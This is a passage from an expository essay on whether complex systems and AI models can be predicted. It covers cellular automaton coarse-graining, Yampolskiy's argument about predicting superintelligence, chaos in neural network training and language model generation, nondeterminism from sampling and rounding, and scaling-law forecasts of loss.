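Questions with a time limit are also decidable. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps. Likewise, a language model produces a reply in a limited number of rounds. Its developers can find out exactly what it will write to a given prompt by running a copy with the same random draws and the same arithmetic. They can't do this for every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

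### Predicting the large scale

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram concludes that there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex". The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld object that this assumes forecasters want every detail, which they usually don't. *Prediction* (2010), a review that discusses their work, gives the example of air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions but we can still forecast the temperature.

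In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells of cellular automata into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, discarding some of the detail. They then searched for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells' later states from their earlier ones. They required an exact match, so running the original automaton and then coarsening the result always had to give the same answer as coarsening the starting state and then running the new rule.

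Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided each row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Each step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146, so a solid stretch of black blocks loses one block from each end every three steps. We therefore know that a stretch nine blocks long will be gone after 15 steps, however complicated the pattern around it becomes.

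They found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. Rule 30 was one of the 16 failures, and they didn't know whether a bigger search would succeed. Rule 146 isn't known to be irreducible, so Rule 110, which is universal, is the more telling case. It has a predictable coarse version, but a trivial one. That version records only whether each block of five cells is 01010, a sequence Rule 110 never produces, so the answer is always no after the first step.

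*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) gives a better example, a universal automaton whose cells have 14 possible states. Its designers had left part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps so that a cell keeps its state. In the coarse version, cells have four possible states and never change. This version represents three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

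Their numerical experiments also suggest that almost every automaton has some coarse rule if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks needs a huge table, but the table is full of regularities because all of it follows from the small rule for single cells. They have not proved that almost every automaton has a coarse rule, and some of the evidence involves coarse rules as uninformative as the one for Rule 110.

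These results show that an irreducible system can have useful, predictable features, but not that we can predict every large-scale feature we care about. For example, whether a program ever stops is a very coarse question, yet it is undecidable in general. The coarse rules that exist depend on the system and may not cover what a forecaster wants to know.

### Can we predict something smarter than ourselves?

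Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a different argument, based on intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

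The contradiction arises only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can predict a chess engine's next move when it has only one legal move, and often when it can take a queen for free. So the proof could show at most that a person will fail to predict some decisions.

Someone who can predict a system's decisions also may not be as smart as the system, because that depends on how they make the predictions. A person with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can predict its every move by running the copy, without getting better at chess. To exclude such cases, the argument has to cover only predictions people make with their own abilities.

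Almost anyone can predict that a modern chess engine will beat them without predicting its moves. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, knew only that it would try to win, not which moves it would make. He also accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

A narrower version of his argument is sound. Suppose a chess engine reliably beats a certain player. If she could predict its move in every position, she could play the same moves and do as well as it does. Since she can't play that well, she must get some of its moves wrong, including some that affect the result. The same reasoning applies to any task in which knowing the right choice is enough to make it. If a system reliably outperforms a person at such a task, the person cannot, unaided and in the time available, predict all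 the choices that give the system its advantage, though there may be only a few such choices.

This version doesn't support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. A chess program's moves may surprise its opponent, but they are all legal chess moves and hurt no one. To conclude that a system's unforeseen actions are dangerous, we would need to know what else the system can do.

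To predict that the engine will win, we also need to know that winning is its goal. Yampolskiy points out that in most real-world cases, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that we could still use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, even in a world dominated by AI. But a vaguer idea of the system's goal lets us predict less about the result.

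## Is the training of a neural network chaotic?

A neural network in training is a dynamical system whose state is the network's weights. In its simplest form, the rule for updating them is gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step down the slope of the loss.

A tiny change to the weights at the very start of training can lead to a different final network, but the same change made a little later has little effect. Only part of this sensitivity is chaos in the strict sense, and the size of that part depends largely on the learning rate η, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

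### Steps that are too large

Consider a network with a single weight x, and suppose its loss is ½ax², a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The number a is the curvature, which measures how quickly the sides get steeper. The slope at x is ax, so the update is:

next x = x − η × ax = (1 − ηa)x

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the curvature a is 20 in the steepest direction. If the learning rate η is 0.09, each step multiplies the weight x by −0.8. A weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51, switching sides of the bowl at each step but getting closer to the bottom. If η is 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is about 38. The multiplier is exactly −1 when ηa = 2, and above that value each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

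This is instability but not chaos, because the weight runs off to infinity instead of staying within bounds. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, give another example with one weight, w, that does stay within bounds. Its loss is ¼w⁴ − ½w², a W-shaped curve with valleys at −1 and 1, so the update is:

next w = w − η(w³ − w)

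With a small learning rate η, the weight settles at the bottom of one valley. The curvature there is 2, so the weight no longer settles once η passes 1. As η rises further, the weight alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and so on. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a review of about 200 papers, reports that the weight hops chaotically between the valleys from about η = 1.6.

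At η = 2 we can solve the rule exactly. If we write w as √2 sin θ, one step turns it into √2 sin 3θ. The angle triples at each step, instead of doubling as it did in the logistic map, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3. Gradient descent can therefore be chaotic in the strict sense, even with one weight.

### The edge of stability

The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction. Cohen and colleagues tracked the largest curvature, called the sharpness, while training networks by gradient descent on all of the training data at every step. By the reasoning above, training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. They found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches this threshold.

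In one network with η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as in the bowl. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump, but training didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling overall. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. Engineers can avoid it with a small enough learning rate, but training is then much slower. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps rather than 1,000.

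Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the weights don't diverge. In a real loss, unlike a perfect bowl, swinging across a valley also pushes the weights along it, towards places where the valley is wider. Once the sharpness has dropped below the threshold, the swings shrink, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. The exact path is hard to analyse, but as with the weather, the average can be easier to predict. The researchers derived an equation for the path's moving average, which accurately predicted the smoothed course of training in several kinds of network. A later model, *Edge Flow* (2026), also reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then settles.

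A network at the edge of stability is unstable in one sense, but not necessarily chaotic. Farid trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and found that at the edge its loss alternated between slightly higher and slightly lower values. The oscillation became irregular only at larger learning rates. All these results come from training on the full data set at every step. Engineers almost always use small random batches instead, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at any particular value.

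Jiménez-González and colleagues tested for chaos directly by measuring the Lyapunov exponent. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, again on all the data at once. For each starting point, they made several copies of the network, changed every weight by at most 10⁻⁸, and tracked how far apart the copies moved. With η = 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The exponent averaged about 0.68 per step over 50 starting points, so small differences nearly doubled with each step.

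At small learning rates, they found no exponential growth. That changed between about η = 1 and η = 10, whereas a conventional learning rate for this network would be nearer 0.01. The network learned fastest at about η = 7.5, where almost every starting point began to show chaos. The researchers think the chaotic phase helps the network explore many possible weights before it settles. They left out random batches and changes in the learning rate, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to training in practice.

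### One changed weight

Two ordinary training runs differ because they usually start from different random weights and use the data in a different order, and because the chips may round numbers differently. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all these causes. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and changed the copy's weights very slightly. Then they trained both networks to the end on the same data in the same order, so any difference between them had to come from that change.

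They did this mainly with ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, which they trained for about 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their simplest measure of the result was the distance between the two sets of weights. But two networks can be far apart and still lie in the same valley of the loss, so they also blended the networks, averaging their weights in different proportions, and looked for the worst blend. For networks A and B, the loss barrier is the largest value of the following expression for any α between 0 and 1:

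loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − α × loss(A) − (1 − α) × loss(B)

If A and B are in the same valley, every blend works about as well as they do, and the barrier is close to zero. A high barrier means a ridge separates them.

However, a barrier may appear even between networks that do exactly the same thing. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not its answers. The researchers therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, and measured the barrier again. Finally, they compared the numbers the two networks produce just before the output layer when given the same pictures, to see whether they represent the pictures in a similar way.

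At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough. When the researchers made the same changes 125 steps later, only 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only a change as large as 10% of the size of the initial weights produced any barrier.

Reordering the neurons did not reduce the barriers. A better matching method might, but Altıntaş and colleagues consider this unlikely. Changes made earlier in training, and larger changes, also made the two networks' internal representations less similar. When the researchers combined the outputs of the two finished networks, pairs with less similar representations classified new pictures more accurately, as we would expect if the two networks made different mistakes. So the single change probably produced a network that works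 differently, not the same network with its neurons in another order.

The size of the effect depends on how engineers set up the training. Larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all made training more stable. But even a wide network with a slow initial increase was sensitive to changes at step 0.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar pattern in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They made changes of size 10⁻⁷ at various points in the training of ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another image network. In VGG-16, a change during the first 2,500 steps could lead to a large barrier, but a later change did not. In ResNet-20, the turning point came between 100 and 500 steps, which fits the drop that Altıntaş and colleagues saw by step 125. Zhou and colleagues also measured how a training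 step on one picture affected the network's answers to others. The pattern of these effects changed greatly before the turning point and stayed within a narrow range afterwards, although the networks were still learning.

Engineers often take a trained network and train it further on a new task, which they call fine-tuning. Altıntaş and colleagues found that this is generally far more stable than training from random weights. When they fine-tuned a larger image network, ResNet-50, it was more stable if its original training had lasted longer.

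Language models did not follow this rule. The researchers took versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million training steps and fine-tuned them on five tasks. On two of the tasks, the version trained longest before fine-tuning had the largest barriers. Longer original training also made OLMo, a model that generates text, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The researchers speculate that long training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. We should be careful about applying results from small image networks to large language models.

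### Is early sensitivity really chaos?

Altıntaş and colleagues call the early phase of training "chaotic", but the distance they measured between the networks grew without following the exponential formula for chaos. The curves for large and small initial changes were also almost the same.

One possible explanation is that the growth was exponential only briefly, as it was for 30 steps in the digit-recognition network, and ended too soon to show up in a graph of 25,000 steps. The researchers leave the question open.

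The strict definition of chaos fits training badly, partly because most runs settle down. The Lyapunov exponent is also a long-run average, but training stops after a fixed number of steps. And the update rule keeps changing, because engineers alter the learning rate along the way and each random batch gives a slightly different update.

For training with random batches, the exponent still has a precise meaning close to a solution. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem about typical points where the loss is at its lowest. If the exponent at such a point is negative, training that gets close enough can settle there, and if it is positive, the point is unstable. The exponent at these points shows where training can settle, but not whether the whole run is chaotic.

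Jiménez-González and colleagues found what is best called transient chaos, which lasts for a while and then ends. On Heninger's pinball table, for example, errors grow exponentially only while the ball is bouncing between the disks. Once the ball escapes, it rolls away in a straight line and the errors grow slowly, but its direction depends on all the earlier bounces. At ordinary learning rates, researchers have clearly shown that tiny early changes affect the final network, but not that those changes grow exponentially.

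### The border between success and failure

Training can also be sensitive to its settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network with 16 hidden neurons and gave each of its two layers its own learning rate. He drew maps with one learning rate along each axis, and coloured each point blue if training worked and red if the loss grew towards infinity. Each map has 4,096 × 4,096 points, with one training run per point, which makes almost 17 million runs.

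He then zoomed in on the border between the colours about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and the border never became smooth. It is a fractal, with detail over more than ten orders of magnitude. The edge of the Mandelbrot set is also a fractal, and it too separates settings that keep a repeated calculation within bounds from settings that don't.

Sohl-Dickstein found fractal borders in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a single training example. Their fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the work to transformers. A smooth line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area 2. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), researchers got fractal borders without a complicated network, by adding ripples to a simple loss function.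 The borders became fractal once the ripples were strong enough that the loss no longer curved upwards everywhere.

Close to the border, we may need to know the learning rates to many decimal places to tell whether training will work, though it's easy to tell further away. This matters in practice because the best settings are often near the border. But Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to examine, and he points out that parts of the border are not fractal. For example, if the first layer learns extremely slowly, the problem becomes linear regression, which can be solved exactly. "Chaotic" is also a loose word for this result, because the result mostly concerns small differences in the settings rather than in the starting weights, and because the runs on one side of the border don't stay within bounds.

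### How different are the finished networks?

Researchers usually measure how much training runs vary by changing the random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The differences between these runs show the range of networks that the same training procedure can produce, but they don't prove that training is chaotic, because changing the seed is a much bigger change than altering one weight.

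Average scores often stay about the same from one training run to the next, even when individual answers change. For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that networks from two runs disagree on about as many new pictures as each gets wrong. If two networks each classify 92% of pictures correctly, they disagree on about 8% of them, whereas they would never disagree if they made exactly the same mistakes.

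van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found something similar in language models. They compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. But on individual questions they agreed only moderately, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, this means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can only guess at.

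*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection, using five seeds of each size. Up to about step 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each token is. Then, until about step 2,000, they grew apart as they learned to use context, even though every model was improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not.

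The models ended up close together on common words such as "the". On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. The models had seen few examples of these words, so this gives some idea of how much the seed matters for unfamiliar inputs. But a rare word in ordinary English is much more familiar than a completely new kind of situation, where the differences could be larger.

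In bigger models, too, average scores vary little between random seeds, though scores on narrow skills can vary more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights was trained with three different seeds. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), researchers scored language models from 0 to 1 on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical pattern and a training set-up, with three seeds for each. The three scores differed by 0.02 or less for half of the combinations, but by 0.16 or more for one in ten.

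The final part of training seems to add very little variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a model's training on three separate sets of data, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Fine-tuning can be much less reliable, especially on a single task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had compared training methods before checking how much the score changed when the same method was run twice. Changing only the seed moved the score about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

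The argument about new forms of life depends on training producing things that nobody foresees. Nobody can predict exactly which network a run will produce, but in these experiments the possible results were mostly networks of the same kind with similar average scores, which is much less surprising than a new form of life. However, networks with similar average scores can still respond differently to unusual inputs, so engineers who have tested one network thoroughly can't assume that another trained in the same way will behave as the first did.

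## Is the behaviour of a trained language model chaotic?

Two processes in a trained model could be chaotic. One is the processing of an input through the layers, where the state is the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The other is generation, where each step is a full pass through the layers and the new token becomes part of the next input. Errors can grow in one process and die out in the other.

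### From layer to layer

The theory starts with networks that nobody has trained yet, whose weights are random. Suppose we give such a network two similar inputs. Each layer multiplies the difference between them by its weights, which can enlarge it, and then applies its simple fixed function, which shrinks the difference wherever that function is nearly flat. Farid credits Poole and colleagues (2016) with showing that, in very wide networks, the outcome depends on one number:

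χ = variance of the weights × average squared slope of the function

The variance here is scaled by the number of connections into each neuron. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two similar inputs by about χ. The inputs move closer together if χ is below 1, which researchers call order, and farther apart if it is above 1, which they call chaos. After 50 layers, a χ of 0.9 reduces the distance itself to about 7% of its original size, while a χ of 1.1 increases it to about 11 times its original size.

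In a 2017 follow-up paper, Schoenholz and colleagues found that very deep networks can be trained only if χ starts close to 1. If χ is too low, every input ends up as nearly the same list of numbers and the last layers can't distinguish them, while a χ that is too high turns two inputs that should get the same answer into unrelated lists.

The term "chaos" applies only loosely to a real network, for the same reasons as in training. A pass stops after a fixed number of steps, and the rule changes between steps because each layer has its own weights. Farid puts the number of layers in language models at between 6 and about 100. Researchers can still measure a finite-time exponent, which is the average growth rate of small differences across those layers. If it is positive, the differences grow, but only until the last layer.

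Farid measured such exponents in two small models from Pythia, a family whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In the 12-layer model, the average layer stretched the differences it was most sensitive to by a factor of 1.8 at the start of training and 8.8 at the end, not counting the general growth of the numbers. But the exponent for all 12 layers together rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer, because the differences that one layer stretches most are usually not those that the next layer stretches most. He used only eight prompts, each cut to 16 tokens.

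Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked a small change through two other small models. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers, they suggest because the network was converging on a next token. Doubling the initial change also doubled its size in the middle layers. A single pass therefore amplifies an error by a limited factor, and what happens next depends on how the output is fed back as input.

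### When the output is text

Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so generation is deterministic. It still cannot be chaotic in the strict sense, which requires arbitrarily small differences between starting states, because the smallest possible change to a text is one token. If the model's input is limited to a fixed number of tokens, there are also only finitely many possible inputs, so the output must eventually repeat, as Rule 30 does on a ring of cells.

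A loop could take longer to appear than anyone could wait, but small models often fall into one within a page. Farid ran GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 40 prompts with greedy decoding. In 37 cases the text fell into a loop within 320 tokens, repeating a passage of 4 to 53 tokens.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in a more recent model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The words of a prompt can't be changed by a tiny amount, so they added a random change, with a total size between 0.00025 and 0.0005, to the numbers that represent those words inside the model. They then let the model generate text greedily and compared the runs.

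In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the difference between the runs' internal states often shrank, so the measured exponent was negative. Once the runs produced different tokens, they separated rapidly until they were as far apart as they could get.

The jump comes from the way the program picks tokens. Suppose the two leading candidates have probabilities of 40.1% and 39.9%. A change of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reverse their order, and the next input is then a different token. If the lead is 60% to 20%, the same change has no effect on the text. Picking a token therefore usually erases small errors but occasionally turns one into a large error.

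This is also why Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. The formula for chaos describes smooth exponential growth, so it fitted the jumps in their data badly. They recommend instead counting the tokens until two runs first differ. The separation between runs looked smoother when they compared the meanings of whole sentences, but they attributed this to averaging over many tokens.

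Although picking a token erases small errors, the runs can still diverge because the model continues to draw on the altered prompt. It uses earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and the researchers tested the role of attention by limiting how far back it could reach. With a window of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt fell outside the window before any token had changed. With a long window, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs eventually diverged.

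The researchers interpret all this as a sign that the system operates near the edge of chaos. Their experiments show that tiny changes can redirect a whole text, at least in the one small model whose texts they compared, but don't show that errors grow exponentially from one token to the next.

### When the output stays continuous

We can avoid the jumps by not picking a token at all. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. If the next token is "cat" with a probability of 60% and "dog" with a probability of 40%, the program can feed back a mixture:

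next input = 0.6 × vector for "cat" + 0.4 × vector for "dog"

This mixture, called a soft token, can change by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied models that repeatedly receive their own soft tokens as input. He kept the prompt fixed and gave the model only its latest soft token, so the state always had the same size (896 numbers in the smallest model). Some experimental reasoning methods also feed back soft tokens, but ordinary chatbots don't, and their text grows as they write.

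Jones varied two settings, steering and temperature. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state without changing any weights. The program divides every token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 99.3% at T = 0.2.

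A small error in the soft token changes in one round by roughly this factor:

(1/T) × spread of the competing tokens' vectors × sensitivity of the network

At a very high temperature, 1/T is so small that errors die out and the model settles into a fixed state. At a low temperature, one token usually takes almost all the probability, so the spread nearly vanishes and errors die out again. Chaos therefore requires several tokens to have substantial probability. In four long runs without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, and at some settings in that range the model repeated itself instead. Eleven of the fourteen models he tested in this way were chaotic at some temperature. With steering, he also found chaos in models with 70 and 72 billion weights.

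His most telling case comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. He steered it with a vector derived from hostile sentences and set the temperature to about 1.55. For 2,000 steps, the most probable token followed the same cycle of seven, a meaningless string that included "I", "Yes" and "heels". Anyone who read only those tokens would have called the system perfectly regular. But its internal state never repeated, and its Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step. The time in which an error doubles is:

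ln 2 / 0.091 ≈ 7.6 steps

So errors nearly double with each repetition of the text. At the last place in the cycle, the winning token is a double line break, whose probability wandered between 0.235 and 0.254. If we knew that probability to within 10⁻¹⁰, the horizon formula says that our error would reach 0.01, about half the range, after:

ln(0.01 / 10⁻¹⁰) / 0.091 ≈ 200 steps

From then on we could predict little about the probability beyond its range, though we could still name the most probable token correctly at every step. The logistic map, 4x(1 − x), behaves in almost the same way. Jones plotted the probability at one repetition against its value at the next and got a curve with a single hump, like the logistic map's. The exponent was about 0.64 per repetition, compared with 0.69 per step for the logistic map.

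This case is the strongest of its kind, but not an isolated one. Along one line of settings, 182 were chaotic, and in 65 of those the most probable tokens repeated exactly. In seven other chaotic cases the chaos did affect the text, and copies that started 10⁻¹⁰ apart first wrote different tokens after 10 to 151 steps.

### What is established so far

Farid's review sorts claims like these into those proved for a simplified model, those measured in trained networks, and those only conjectured. The transition from order to chaos in random networks has been proved for a simplified model. Jaca and colleagues and Jones have measured the divergence of nearby generations in trained networks, although Jones's loop is not ordinary generation. One conjecture is that a long coherent stretch of text is a state that lasts for a while before the text drifts.

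Farid also lists the exponent for generation as an open problem, saying nobody has measured it in language models. The grouping is one researcher's judgement, since his review is a single-author preprint, and he ran his experiments on small models with an ordinary computer processor. But the grouping agrees with what Jaca and colleagues say about their own measurements.

### Other reasons why answers vary

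When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, there is usually a simpler explanation than chaos. Chaos makes existing differences grow, but something else has to cause the first difference, and some differences are large from the start.

The most obvious reason two runs of a language model diverge is deliberate random sampling. Suppose the runs have a 95% chance of picking the same token at each step for as long as their texts agree. The chance that they still agree after 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Sampling can therefore make the texts diverge without the growth of small errors that characterises chaos.

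Randomness can even improve a model's output by helping it escape repeating loops. When Farid sampled from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3, 68% of the texts ended in a loop, compared with 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9. Escaping a loop requires an unlikely token, and the chance of drawing one falls roughly as exp(−gap/T), where T is the temperature and the gap is the difference in score between the token that continues the loop and the highest-scoring alternative.

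A second source is the rounding computers do after each addition, which can make (a + b) + c differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). On the chips that run language models, the order of additions depends partly on which requests are being processed together, so one user's question can change the last digits in the calculations for another's.

Jones measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B by giving it 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. With ordinary greedy decoding, 2.3% of the final answers changed. In three reasoning models that used random sampling, between 10% and 22% changed. The 477 answers that these models finished within their length limits in both runs all stayed the same. But in a later run with a higher limit, 17% of one model's answers still changed, so it isn't clear how often rounding alters an answer when the model has enough room to finish.

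Chaos amplifies small differences such as rounding errors. In his soft-token loop, Jones changed only the batches and compared 192 chaotic settings with 192 repeating ones, using arithmetic with about 16 digits. The most probable tokens changed in 173 of the chaotic cases and 7 of the repeating ones. When he kept the layout of the calculation the same, all the runs were identical to the last digit. With a number format that keeps only two or three digits, the internal states separated within a step or two at almost every setting, chaotic or not. Rounding errors at that precision are large enough to explain the separation without chaos.

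The third source is the wording of the prompt. Jones tried 19 prompts in the soft-token loop, including versions with the words in random order, in a happy or sad tone, or with the opposite instructions. He found chaos with every prompt, in 6% to 15% of the combinations of temperature and steering. But the chaotic combinations for each of the other prompts overlapped with those for the original by only 1% to 37%, so the wording strongly influenced whether the loop was chaotic at a given setting. We can't infer from this how much rewording a question changes an ordinary chatbot's answer.

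Rewording a prompt, like changing the random seed in training, is too large a change to test for chaos. It changes at least one token and often the meaning, so the two outputs are answers to different questions.

### Exact wording and typical behaviour

To reproduce a long reply word for word, a developer needs the same random draws and order of arithmetic, as well as the same weights and prompt. If any of these differs, the model can pick a different token where two were almost equally likely, and the rest of the text can then change, whether or not the process is chaotic in the strict sense.

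Typical behaviour is easier to establish, because we can run the model many times and count the results. At a temperature of 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts passed Farid's automatic tests for text that is neither repetitive nor incoherent, though nobody could have predicted what any of them would be about. At 0.6 and at 0.9, fewer than a quarter passed.

Jones tested whether chaos is related to a model's performance. He gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems and checked whether each prompt's soft-token loop was chaotic. The model's ordinary answers were correct 7.1 percentage points less often on prompts with chaotic loops. But those problems were harder, and the gap disappeared once he controlled for difficulty.

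As with the weather, sensitivity to small errors doesn't produce new kinds of behaviour. The weights determine the probability of every possible reply to a prompt, and a tiny disturbance only helps decide which one appears. Some of those replies may still surprise the developers. A single token, such as a "yes" instead of a "no", can change the rest of the text, and testing can easily miss a rare reply. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 cases in a million similar conversations.

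## What can be forecast about an AI system before it is built?

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers want to know what they will get before they pay for it. They can forecast the loss well, which means they know roughly how well the finished model will predict text on average. They have much more trouble forecasting what it will be able to do, and even more trouble forecasting how it will behave in situations they haven't thought of.

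### Scaling laws

The loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In its simplest form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, the relationship is:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C can stand for the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computing. A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to experiments. The floor is the loss that would remain however large C became, because even a perfect predictor can't always tell which word a writer will choose next. If we subtract the floor from the loss and plot the result against C on logarithmic axes, we get a straight line. Developers can therefore train a series of small, cheap models, fit a line to their results and extend it to predict the loss of the model they want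 to build.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a version with separate terms for model size and data. They fitted it to more than 400 models, but made a mistake in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off a published chart, using the colour of each point, and fitted the formula again:

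loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of:

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530

Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing, and the formula then gives a loss of 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss to 1.96. The first model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 8% (a geometric average), the second 12% and the third 14%. At the floor, the probability would be 16%. The improvements are dependable, but each is smaller than the last and takes more computing.

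The mistake in the original fit shows how extrapolation can go wrong. The program that searched for the best numbers had stopped too early. The two sets of numbers give almost the same answer for a small model, but drift apart as we extend them:

| Weights | Tokens | Loss, corrected fit | Loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 2.106 |
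| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 1.897 |

A 3% difference in the loss matters for planning. Correcting the numbers lowers the recommended amount of data from about 70 tokens per weight to about 20. Even a correct fit becomes less reliable the further it is extended, and no theorem guarantees that the line stays straight. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in computing power widens.

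Forecasters can still do very well with it. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of a series of openly published models, reports a forecast that the Marin team registered before training its largest model, with 25 billion weights. The forecast used 300 times less computing than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Most of that loss is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, so the 0.2% figure makes the forecast look slightly better than it was. If the formula above roughly applies to Marin's model, the error was about 2% of the part that scaling can reduce, which is still very accurate for a forecast made before the model existed.

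### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

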